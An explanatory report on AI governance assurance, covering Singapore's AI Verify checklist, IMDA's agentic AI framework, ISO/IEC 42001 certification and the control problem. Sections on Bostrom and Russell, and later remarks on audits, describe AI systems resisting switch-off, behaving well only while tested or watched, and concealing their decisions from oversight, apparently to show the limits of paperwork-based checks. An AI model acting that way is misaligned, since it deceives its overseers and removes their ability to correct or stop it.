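# Management accountability and human oversight in AI assurance: what is required, how it is checked, and whether it keeps AI under control

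## Accountability, oversight, assurance and the control problem

AI assurance means checking evidence about an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria so that other people have good reason to believe a claim. The claim may be about the system itself, such as that a hiring tool does not favour men. A growing number of laws, standards and voluntary agreements also require companies to support claims about management accountability and human oversight. Management accountability means that identified managers or directors answer for how the company builds and uses AI, and face consequences if they fail. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, override or stop the system.

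An assurance regime is a law, standard or agreement of this kind, including its criteria and its rules on who checks them and how. Most regimes rely on documentary evidence, such as policies, minutes, logs and test reports. These records mainly describe a company's internal governance, meaning the roles, decision rights, policies and checks it uses to direct its AI work. It is harder to establish whether good internal governance keeps the AI under control. A very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, even while the company's records meet every requirement. The control problem is the task of keeping such systems under effective human control.

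### Doing the work, answering for it, stopping it

Being responsible for something means having the task of doing it, while being accountable means answering for how it turns out. People blur the two words in everyday English, and often in official guidance too. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, asks in a playbook for managing AI risk who is "ultimately responsible" for an AI's decisions, where "accountable" would be more precise.

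The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator IMDA, includes an example from the accounting firm PwC that separates accountability from the tasks involved. PwC's Singapore office uses AI to draft sections of internal reports. One team designs, builds and monitors the application, a technology risk team advises on safeguards, and the staff who use the drafts check them first. The "use case owner" stays accountable for responsible use and for making sure that human oversight is in place. If a false figure reaches a finished report, a reviewer has checked the draft badly, and the owner has to explain why the review failed.

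Neither position necessarily brings the authority to stop anything. A head of safety can be responsible for testing a model and accountable for the quality of the tests, yet have no power to stop its release. NIST's playbook also includes the question of whether the person who receives concerns about an AI system has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use.

Authority can also lie at an earlier step than a role chart suggests. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, describes how the payments company Mastercard vets its AI projects. A council of senior data, privacy and security officers must approve any project initially scored as high risk, while low-risk projects go on to development without review. Whoever assigns the score therefore decides whether the council can refuse a project.

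### How much control people have while the system runs

PDPC distinguishes three degrees of human oversight. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. For example, an AI may suggest diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor makes the final decision. With a human over the loop, the system goes ahead while a person supervises and can step in. PDPC's example is a GPS navigator, where drivers can change the route mid-journey if they meet congestion. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them, as when an online shop recommends products automatically.

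To choose among these, PDPC suggests weighing how likely and how severe the harm would be, whether it can be reversed, and whether human involvement is feasible. A wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a poor product recommendation, which a shop can make without human involvement because the shopper still decides whether to buy. In high-speed financial trading, nobody can approve trades one by one. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control, and that the system should shut down safely where human control is impossible.

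That scheme suits single decisions better than it suits AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. IMDA's framework for agents has four levels of oversight. The agent needs a person's approval for every action at the strictest level, at significant steps at the second, and only at critical steps or failures at the third. At the loosest level, a person observes and may audit the actions afterwards. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably before, and recommends that companies track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the agent is nearly always right. To tell which, a company would have to test its reviewers more actively, for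 example by adding known bad requests to the queue.

All this applies to a system already in use. The decision to put it into use also needs an accountable person, even if the system then runs with no human in the loop.

### What a safety sign-off proves

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation, and traces the word to accountancy. It treats shared standards as essential because without them the result is advice rather than assurance.

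A hypothetical company has a rule that no model goes to customers until the head of safety has signed a form confirming that the tests are complete and the remaining risk is acceptable. Such a rule would suit a safety framework, the document in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. The company made forty releases last year. An auditor asks for proof that the rule works, and the company hands over its records.

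| Record | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | The rule exists | Whether anyone applies it |
| The role chart | The head of safety owns the sign-off | Whether he has the skill and power to refuse |
| Signed minutes of one release meeting | The company followed the rule once | The other thirty-nine releases |
| A sample of the year's releases, each with its form | The rule operates | Whether the decisions were right |

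Auditors ask two questions about whether a control works. The first, design effectiveness, is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people carried it out as written. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, adds that those people must have the necessary authority and competence. The invented rule could fail this test even if everyone followed it. If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, the form only records an opinion and cannot block a release. The rule also covers only releases to customers, so the company's own engineers could use a powerful model for months before anyone had to sign. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that external assurance at the time largely did not cover the risks of such internal use.

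A control operates effectively if people carried it out as written over a period. PCAOB ranks the ways of testing this by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting the records, and performing the control again. It does not accept asking staff as sufficient alone. Performing the sign-off again means giving a competent person the test results the head of safety had and seeing whether that person reaches the same decision. Testing over a longer period also gives more evidence.

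To find unsigned releases, an auditor has to sample from the log of what the company actually released and look for the form behind each entry, because a sample from the folder of signed forms will contain only signed forms. Even then, if two of the forty releases went out unsigned, a random sample of fifteen misses both about 38 per cent of the time (25/40 × 24/39). She can avoid this by checking all forty, but she probably could not check thousands of small updates.

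Even if she checks all forty approvals and finds a valid signature on each, she still does not know whether the head of safety was right to sign. The tests may have missed a dangerous ability, and repeating his review would not reveal it because the review relied on the same flawed results. Engineers may also have changed the model after the tests. Gomez and colleagues propose some checks that go beyond signatures: verifying cryptographically that the model customers received is the one the evaluators tested, searching board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections, and looking for documented cases where the safety framework halted or changed a release. If an auditor finds forty approvals and no refusals, she should at least look into why.

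Their cautionary case is Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. A reviewer who read only the governance documents could have found much to approve of.

The obvious response is to assess both process and results, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) do in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They interview the people involved at each stage and examine the data, models and test results. They assume that process shapes how systems behave, calling this a widely accepted premise, and say that proving it would need long studies across many fields. So when an auditor finds that a company runs its sign-offs well, that is only indirect evidence about how its model behaves.

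### The three lines model

The head of safety works for the company whose models he approves. Large organisations commonly manage this kind of conflict of interest with the three lines model, which divides work between those who take risks, those who monitor those risks and the internal auditors who check both. Its standard description comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

In the invented company, the first line is the team that builds and releases models, which remains responsible for managing the risks it creates. The second line is the head of safety and his staff, who supply expertise and challenge the builders. The third line is internal audit, which is part of the company but independent of the teams it checks, and reports to the board. The board oversees all three lines and is accountable to outsiders for the whole arrangement. It hires and fires the chief auditor and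 meets with them without management present.

According to the IIA, the second line can have its own reporting line to the board but is "never fully independent from management", because it takes part in management's decisions. A safety sign-off is such a decision, so internal audit should not give it, even though its signature would look more independent. Auditors who gave the sign-off would later be checking their own work, and the IIA expects them to decline to give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for.

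Separate lines require staff and money. NIST says the full model may be impractical for smaller organisations and suggests that they cultivate "effective challenge" instead, where experts question decisions and have enough standing to change them. Internal audit also has a weakness that no reporting line can remove. Gomez and colleagues observe that outsiders may see it as a company checking its own work, especially when they cannot read the findings.

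### The control problem

The IIA defines a control as any action people take to manage risk and make an organisation more likely to meet its goals. The sign-off is a control in this sense. The control problem is a different concept, and its best-known statement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom compared a sponsor who wants an employee to fulfil the sponsor's wishes with a developer who wants an AI to fulfil the developer's, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book. Economists know the sponsor's difficulty well as the principal-agent problem, but the developer's is newer. Bostrom told the interviewer Martin Ford that people can misuse any technology, but that with very advanced AI "the technology could misuse itself". He argued that watching the AI's behaviour will not solve this problem, since a system with other aims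 has reason to behave well for as long as people can still correct it. Instead, developers can limit what the AI is able to do, for example by isolating it or by setting hidden tests that trigger a shutdown, or they can try to give it aims that serve people. A summary from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explains that either remedy has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage over human beings.

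The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar worry from engineering. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* starts from the usual way of building AI, in which people set an objective and the machine finds the means. Outside the laboratory, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective would take steps to secure it, such as acquiring resources and resisting interference, including attempts to switch it off. Russell quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 already expected machines to take control at some stage. According to a Cato Institute review, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them, and humans could end up in the same position with more intelligent machines.

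Russell also draws the comparison with employers and employees, but he sees an important difference in that a machine, unlike an employee, has only the interests people build into it. He therefore proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has some reason to let a person switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that the machine has misjudged.

Some readers of Bostrom thought he overstated the danger. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who felt that the book gave too little thought to simply cutting the power, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers to keep correcting AI systems as they correct other machines. Both replies work only if people notice the problem while they can still act.

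Managers' control of a company is thus different from people's control of an AI system. Even if the head of safety in the example of the forty signatures were competent, had full authority to refuse and read every test report with care, one of the models could recognise the tests and behave well only while they lasted. The managers would then control their company without anyone controlling the model. Dismissal, fines and disgrace give managers a reason to do their jobs, but the model does not face them. The two kinds of control overlap in places, most plainly where someone must notice that a system is misbehaving and have the power to shut it down. Researchers disagree about how much one contributes to the other.

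### Four questions for every regime

1. Who answers for the system, and can that person stop the work? A title on a role chart settles neither half.
2. What counts as evidence? A regime that accepts a written policy supports a much weaker conclusion than one that requires a year of release records or a repeat of the tests.
3. Who checks the evidence, and what can they see? An employee, a paying client's auditor and a government inspector have different reasons to look hard, and none of them can test a model from its paperwork.
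4. What would the check reveal about a system acting against its developers' intentions? If the only evidence of good behaviour comes from tests that the system could recognise, a complete file of signed reports would look the same whether or not it was behaving well for the test.

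## Singapore's AI Verify: a checklist answered with documents

AI Verify is a voluntary scheme that companies can use to show that they build and run an AI system responsibly. IMDA and PDPC launched a trial version in May 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation, a body under IMDA, now publishes it. One part is software that runs technical tests on a model, such as whether its error rates differ between men and women. The other is a checklist about how the company built and manages the system. The checklist covers eleven principles, including accountability and "human agency and oversight". Those two have no technical tests, so a company supports its answers on them entirely with documents.

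### From a principle to a yes or no

The 2025 edition, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, splits each principle into outcomes the company should achieve. For each outcome, it lists one or more processes, or steps towards that outcome, and describes the evidence that would show the company followed each process.

Under the accountability principle, for instance, organisations should have structures and people who answer for the proper functioning of their AI. One of its outcomes is a policy for deactivating AI systems safely. The process is to write a manual on deactivating a model, covering data leaks and how far users depend on the model, and to plan how to inform those affected. The evidence is the manual and its criteria for deactivation. The company then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can elaborate in a text box.

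According to the software's user guide, AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, "yes" means that the company has implemented the item and has documentary evidence of it, "no" means that it has not, and "not applicable" means that the item is irrelevant to the use in question. The company uses the text box to describe its evidence or give its reasons. A company that trains its staff well but keeps no records should therefore answer "no" on training. It can answer "yes" on having a deactivation manual even if nobody has opened the manual for three years, because the check requires only the manual.

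The company that develops or owns the system normally fills in the checklist itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, a think tank's guide to the launch version, describes it as a voluntary self-assessment, which spares companies from handing their code or data to anyone. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the scheme's web page, also recommends the checklist to internal compliance teams and external auditors who want to validate a client's answers. No rule obliges a company to hire an external auditor, so it is quite possible that nobody outside the company ever looks at the files.

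The software finishes by producing a report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows one for an imaginary firm whose model predicts whether borrowers will default. The firm answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 checks in that edition, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The report describes the checklist as completed, which means only that the firm answered every item, since there is no pass mark. It also states that documentary evidence exists for the 32 items, but this is based on the firm's own answers. The firm answered "no" to three of the eight checks on human oversight. The report warns that people may be unable to intervene if the system fails and recommends that the firm review its arrangements, but the firm decides what to do next.

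### What the accountability and oversight checks ask for

The framework document has 16 accountability checks, but the foundation's web page gives the number as 14. Both give 9 checks on human oversight. The 2023 edition had 8 of each.

Several checks concern roles and responsibilities. The company should adapt its reporting lines and rules, perhaps using the three lines model, and set up an AI governance committee with members from fields such as data science, law, risk and ethics. If a committee is impractical, the company can put AI under an existing risk or compliance structure. It needs an incident process that covers how "the accountable party" responds when something goes wrong, and clear divisions of responsibility with suppliers and customers. The people who review models should be different from those who train and deploy them. None of these checks requires the company to state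 who the accountable party is, whether that person could refuse a release, or what would happen to them after a failure. The nearest thing to a power of refusal appears under another check, where one example of acceptable evidence is that high-risk systems go to management or the committee for approval before launch.

Under one detailed check, the company should define who may see the code and data, start a training run, deploy a model, or change the access rules. This is among the stronger items because an auditor who has the documented rules can compare them with the permissions on the live system. Under a related check, the company should keep an audit trail that links each prediction to the version of the model that made it.

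The checks on training are weaker than they appear. One of the oversight outcomes is that people who use, review or sponsor the system are "adequately trained and equipped" to oversee it, but the two processes under this outcome are a guided procedure for documenting important information and a data management system. The evidence of training appears under accountability and is a list of courses and the staff who attended them, which cannot show whether a loan officer can spot a bad recommendation.

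Several principles cover overriding or stopping a system. The company should define whether humans are in, over or out of the loop, and it may choose any of the three. It should consider designing the system to flag decisions it is unsure about for human review, and should keep a record of the times people overrode it. The accountability principle covers the deactivation manual, the safety principle covers a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable, and the robustness principle includes a suggestion to pause a system that crosses a performance threshold, if pausing is safe. The checklist does not include a rehearsal in which someone actually stops the system.

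The other accountability checks cover topics such as the company's general AI policy, the choice of suppliers, the limits of models bought from outside, feedback from affected groups, an inventory of AI systems, and a comparison with non-AI alternatives. The other oversight checks call for a way of detecting unusual inputs, a review before launch that non-technical teams can follow, a schedule for retesting, and a declaration of where the AI complements or replaces a human decision-maker. Seven of the nine oversight checks list a procedure manual as an example of suitable evidence. A manual can support a judgement about design effectiveness but not operating effectiveness, and only a few of the checks call for records of what people did.

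### Three checks on a loan-screening model

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The bank approves those with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and passes those with uncertain scores to loan officers.

The first check requires reviewers to be distinct from the people who train and deploy the model, and requires evidence of a strategy for independent oversight. The bank files a two-page policy that creates a review team, together with a register of the team's reviews. The reviewers are different people from the developers, so the bank can truthfully answer "yes". But the team is not independent, because it reports to the head of lending, who wants the launch and whose bonus depends on how many loans the bank makes. The team sees each new version two days before launch and can comment on it, but cannot block it.

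For the check on uncertain cases and overrides, the bank files its procedure for flagging applications and a monthly log of the decisions that officers reversed. Two officers receive 400 flagged applications a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each if they do nothing else for eight hours. They reverse two decisions a day, or 0.5 per cent, and the log records both. The model also selects which applications to flag. If it was trained on data from years of low interest rates, its predictions about borrowers with variable-rate debts may be wrong with high confidence, and those applications never reach an officer. The check on unusual inputs might catch some of them, but not if the applicants look the same as before and only the economy has changed.

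The bank's deactivation manual allows the head of lending to switch the model off, after which human underwriters take over. As the framework suggests, it also has a paragraph on the bank's dependence on the model. The bank had sixty underwriters when it wrote the manual and now has eight, so the head of lending no longer has a practical way to use his authority to stop the system. After a wave of complaints about wrongful rejections, he works out that switching off the model would stop most lending for weeks, and leaves it on.

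An external auditor could discover all this fairly easily by asking whom the review team reports to, timing the officers, slipping some plainly bad applications into their queue, and having the bank run without the model for a day. The framework invites auditors to validate the answers, but the evidence it lists for these checks would not lead them to do any of this.

### What companies got out of it

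Most published accounts of using AI Verify come from companies that volunteered for pilots, and the AI Verify Foundation chose which accounts to publish, so they probably lean favourable. Singapore Airlines tried an early version on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about human resources. The foundation's *From beta testing to success* reports that the airline spent substantial time learning how the scheme organised its principles and documenting the results. The technical tests did not support Joey's type of model, so the airline relied on the process checks where it could. It later added tests of the principles at different stages of development, improved its model card (a summary of what a model is for and how it performs), and kept teaching staff about responsible AI. These steps changed its internal governance, but the account does not measure whether Joey or its supervision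 improved.

IBM ran its pilot on credit risk, which is close to the invented bank's business. AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* reports positive feedback on the process but notes that the technical tests of robustness, explainability and fairness needed more work because the underlying science was young. The limits both accounts describe in the technical tests may help explain why schemes like this one rely so heavily on process checks.

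### Generative AI and outside testers

In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. The framework now has 106 checks across all principles, up from 85, according to its web page. The new material includes labels for AI-generated content, filters against illegal or dangerous output, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. All the accountability and oversight checks apply to both traditional and generative AI, so the bank would answer the same questions about a chatbot that gives financial advice as about its loan model.

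The framework has little that would catch a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. One robustness check comes close, in which companies evaluate performance in real-world conditions to find problems that controlled tests may miss. But it covers ordinary failures, such as a drop in accuracy when the data change. A model that concealed what it was doing would probably not flag its own decisions for human review either, so the override log would have few entries, which could wrongly reassure reviewers.

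The Global AI Assurance Pilot, a separate programme, brought in outside testers. It started in February 2025, involved more than 33 companies and produced 17 case studies on the technical testing of generative AI applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. In one case, PwC independently tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts client emails for relationship managers, according to PwC UK's *Building trust in AI*. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how the tool draws on the client's investment preferences and risk profile and the bank's view of the markets. Independent testing is better evidence of how a system behaves than a company's own checklist answers, but a good test result would not establish that a manager at the bank could withdraw the tool. The testing guidance that came out of the pilot is also voluntary, according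 to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board.

### Who answers for an agent

Singapore then turned to AI agents. The digital ministry announced a framework for them in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA issued a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance rather than a checklist, and it goes further than AI Verify in setting out what people should do.

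Its premise is that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and it sketches how to divide the work. Senior leaders set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, which the company ties to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two options leave a gap because neither identifies a person who can answer for a mistake.

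IMDA recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, such as deleting data, making a payment, or opening a database the agent doesn't normally use. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the company can require the reviewer to write down a reason. If no reviewer can be reached, the default should be to refuse. Companies should also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and make sure reviewers know enough about the subject to judge. These checks, along with the recommended tracking of override rates and response times, would have given the invented bank good reason to worry about its two loan officers.

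Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy shows some of the trade-offs. It can read files without asking. An engineer's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy still asks again if a command of an approved type looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps engineers who cannot easily read them but leaves them dependent on the explanation. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

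For this reason, the most useful part of the guidance for the control problem may be its preference for hard limits over instructions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should remove its access rather than just tell it not to use the tool. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy firm, applies this to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it, whether the cause is a reasoning error or a malicious instruction. The limit works whatever the agent's intentions, as long as the agent cannot get around the hardware. It also leaves a record, and an auditor can test the limit by attempting a forbidden payment.

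### Interviews in place of files

In the third-party assurance prototype by Kim and colleagues, the assessor first identifies named individuals in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix sets out how far each role should be involved at each stage, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people with prepared questions and collects data, code and documentation. Using a maturity matrix, the assessor rates the process and the results separately at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and then reports one of four overall grades for the system. One of the four means that the assessor had inadequate access, and a company that withholds its files receives that grade. With AI Verify's checklist, by contrast, the company decides which questions do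 not apply.

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed four employees at the firm and seven people at the agency, and asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

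The interviews revealed details that a company would be unlikely to put in a file. At the private firm, leaders had pushed for the document tool because the business wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. A designer called it "building something that no one was asking for". AI Verify includes a check on consulting end users early, but the required evidence is communication about how the technology works and how the company will deploy it, so an email announcing the tool might be enough. At the housing agency, one user of the tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and some of the early knowledge was lost when people left.

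These trials tested only half of the method, because Kim and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not collect either system's data, performance records or documentation. The PCAOB considers asking staff the weakest form of audit evidence, and the same staff could have given a more flattering account if a contract had depended on the grade. The researchers also applied the prototype themselves and revised it between the first case and the second. The experts mostly found it sound and usable, though one thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, the kind frontier developers build. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the work.

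The main obstacle to adoption was incentives. The researchers concluded that companies do not currently have enough incentive to undergo third-party assurance. A lawyer at a large car company told them that they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Participants also worried about the time and money it would take.

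### The case for checklists

This reluctance is a good argument for a modest check like AI Verify. The foundation provides the checklist for free, and a company can complete it without hiring anyone or revealing its code. It still takes staff time, as Singapore Airlines found, but probably far less than a series of one- to two-hour interviews followed by an expert assessment. If companies refuse the more demanding check, a self-assessment may be the only check that happens.

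Checklists also make it easier to compare companies. A customer choosing between two suppliers can ask both how they handle overrides and whether they keep a log. The total number of yeses is much less comparable, because each company decides what is "not applicable" and how good a document has to be, so a bank with 32 yeses could easily have better oversight than one with 60. The foundation has also matched its checks to other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, so that a company can reuse some of its work.

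Perhaps the best argument for the checklist is that someone has to write the answers. A company that has never decided who is responsible for its loan model will discover this when it reaches the questions on roles, and must then choose someone, answer "no" or lie. This helps most when the company wants to find its own gaps. It does little to restrain a company that only wants a presentable report, because the same people write the policy, complete the checklist and decide whether anyone else can see the documents. But even if a company appoints an owner for the model only to complete the form, a later examiner will have someone to question.

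## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2023. A company can follow the standard without being certified, or it can pay an independent certifier to audit it and issue a certificate. To be certified, a company must let auditors read its records and question its staff, and then let them return every year, whereas it can complete Singapore's AI Verify checklist without showing anyone its files. A European edition followed in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), although the EU AI Act has its own quality-management duties.

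### Why it certifies procedures and not models

The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), defines a management system as the linked parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. ISO 9001 takes the same approach to quality, and ISO 14001 to environmental management. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a procedure for catching faulty parts, but the certifier does not inspect the parts customers receive.

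The standard works this way partly because it applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. No single test would suit both a clinic that buys a tool for reading scans and a company that trains large models. AI systems also change, and some keep learning while in use. A procedure for retesting applies to every version, whereas customers can learn little about the next version from a test of the current one.

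The drawback is that each company largely sets its own targets. The draft avoids specific guidance on management processes, and the standard mandates no specific AI controls, according to Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001*. Two companies can therefore both hold the certificate even if one tests its models far more rigorously than the other.

The international rules for certifiers, which India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. They also bar the company from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. Companies sometimes describe their certification more loosely. For example, Google Cloud tells customers that the Gemini app is certified, although the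 certificate is for how Google manages the app.

### What top managers have to do

Clause 5 of the standard covers leadership. According to Hicomply (2025), a compliance software vendor, the clause keeps responsibility for AI risk and ethics with top management, who must set an AI policy, assign roles and promote an ethical culture. Auditors often look for evidence of this in meeting records, resource allocations and policy approvals.

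Under the draft's definitions, "top management" is the person or group that directs whatever part of the company the management system covers. If a developer certifies only its chatbot for businesses, the head of that product could approve the policy, assign the roles and chair the reviews. The auditors might never meet the chief executive, who decides how fast the company trains its next model.

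Clause 9 requires internal audits of whether the company follows the standard and its own rules, and a management review in which top managers consider the results and decide what to change. NIST matched its own risk framework to the draft standard and linked executives' responsibility for decisions about AI risk to the parts on leadership, AI policy and management review. Records of these show that senior people met and made decisions about AI, but they need not identify one person who is accountable for a particular model. The certifier's only real sanction is to refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

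Annex A adds 38 controls on matters from data quality to suppliers. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* maps them to the corresponding AI Verify checks. Two controls on internal organisation cover AI roles and responsibilities and the reporting of concerns. The reporting control could matter for keeping AI under control, because an engineer who sees a model behaving strangely needs somewhere to report it. An auditor can test this control by asking staff whether they know how to report a concern and by tracing what happened to an old report. Three more controls cover responsible use: the processes for it, the objectives, and the intended use of each system.

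None of the 38 controls has human oversight or shutdown in its title. NIST matched its item on human oversight processes to the guidance on responsible development, technical documentation and information for users. AI Verify Foundation matched its oversight checks to a group of controls on a system's life cycle, including testing, deployment, monitoring and event logs. An auditor may have to read several documents to find out who can stop a system.

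### How a company gets the certificate

The invented company, with its forty releases a year and a head of safety who must sign off each one, begins by proposing a scope, such as the development and provision of its chatbot for businesses. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and gives reasons for leaving others out. The certificate must cite the version of this statement, so a customer with both documents can see which list of controls the auditors worked from.

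Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it cannot do an adequate audit without this material, the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

In stage 1, the auditors read documents. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists typical ones, including the AI policy, risk and impact assessments, records of staff competence, event logs, internal audit reports and the results of management reviews. The auditors use these to judge how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for the next stage. In the invented company, they would find the sign-off rule at this stage and could ask whether the chief executive can overrule it.

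In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. According to NABCB's text of the rules, they must use interviews, observation and a review of records. They might pick ten of the forty releases, look for the signed form for each, ask the head of safety how he reaches his decisions, and sit in on a release meeting. This gives them some evidence of operating effectiveness, which a completed AI Verify checklist does not. But the rules do not require them to run the model or repeat its safety tests, so the audit could miss a model that behaved well only during those tests.

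The company also agrees the audit dates in advance, can object to particular auditors, and normally provides a guide to accompany each of them. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the company that they saw only a sample of the information, which leaves some uncertainty.

If one of the ten forms is missing, the auditors record a nonconformity, citing the requirement the company failed to meet and the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the solution, so the company has to find both. If they class the failure as major, the certifier must verify the correction before granting the certificate, and if it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor failure, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be the ones who carried out the audit.

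The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit in the first and second years and for recertification in the third. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system, but it always includes internal audits, management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes. The certifier can make short-notice or unannounced visits, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

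Outsiders see very little of this, because the certifier has to keep what it learns confidential. But they can ask the certifier for the scope and status of a company's certificate, and it has to tell them except in unusual cases.

### What certifiers themselves must do

ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems beyond those that apply to certifiers in any field (ISO, 2025).

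Many of these concern competence. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that covers auditing. An auditor also needs earlier experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, impact assessment and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. One year of work with AI is probably enough to tell whether a company follows its testing procedure, but hardly enough to judge whether the tests would expose a model that hides what it can do. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can also qualify with experience of three information-security audits instead of three audits under ISO/IEC 42001.

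Other requirements protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not carry out its clients' internal audits, outsource the certification audit, or advise clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Clients still pay the certifier's fees, and the certifier has to show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement. An accreditation body such as NABCB also checks the certifier, starting with a review of its documents.

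### Which frontier developers hold it

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the certifier Schellman had certified its AI management system, six months before the special rules for certifiers appeared (Anthropic, 2025). On a support page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Google's certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft has its office assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, audited regularly, and has also obtained certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had been certified for four services, including Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models.

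It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified, but it probably is not. StackPosture, a website that tracks vendors' credentials, listed OpenAI as certified in June. But OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards and not ISO/IEC 42001, and companies usually advertise this certificate when they have it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of audited products, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001 either, though that alone would not settle the matter, because the table also omits two of the standards that the portal lists.

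For companies that hold the certificate, it is hard to tell whether it covers the training of frontier models, because public descriptions mostly name products. Anthropic's announcement mentions policies for how it designs and develops AI systems, which suggests that training could be in scope. But neither the announcement nor the company's entry in an industry registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), states the scope. Google Cloud does not mention training either.

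There is a good argument that training belongs inside the certified scope. Annex A has controls on development processes and development data, and the certifier must ensure that the scope includes every significant process. A company that trains the model behind its chatbot could hardly argue that training is insignificant. Hicomply goes further and says the scope must cover the full life cycle, from design and data collection to monitoring.

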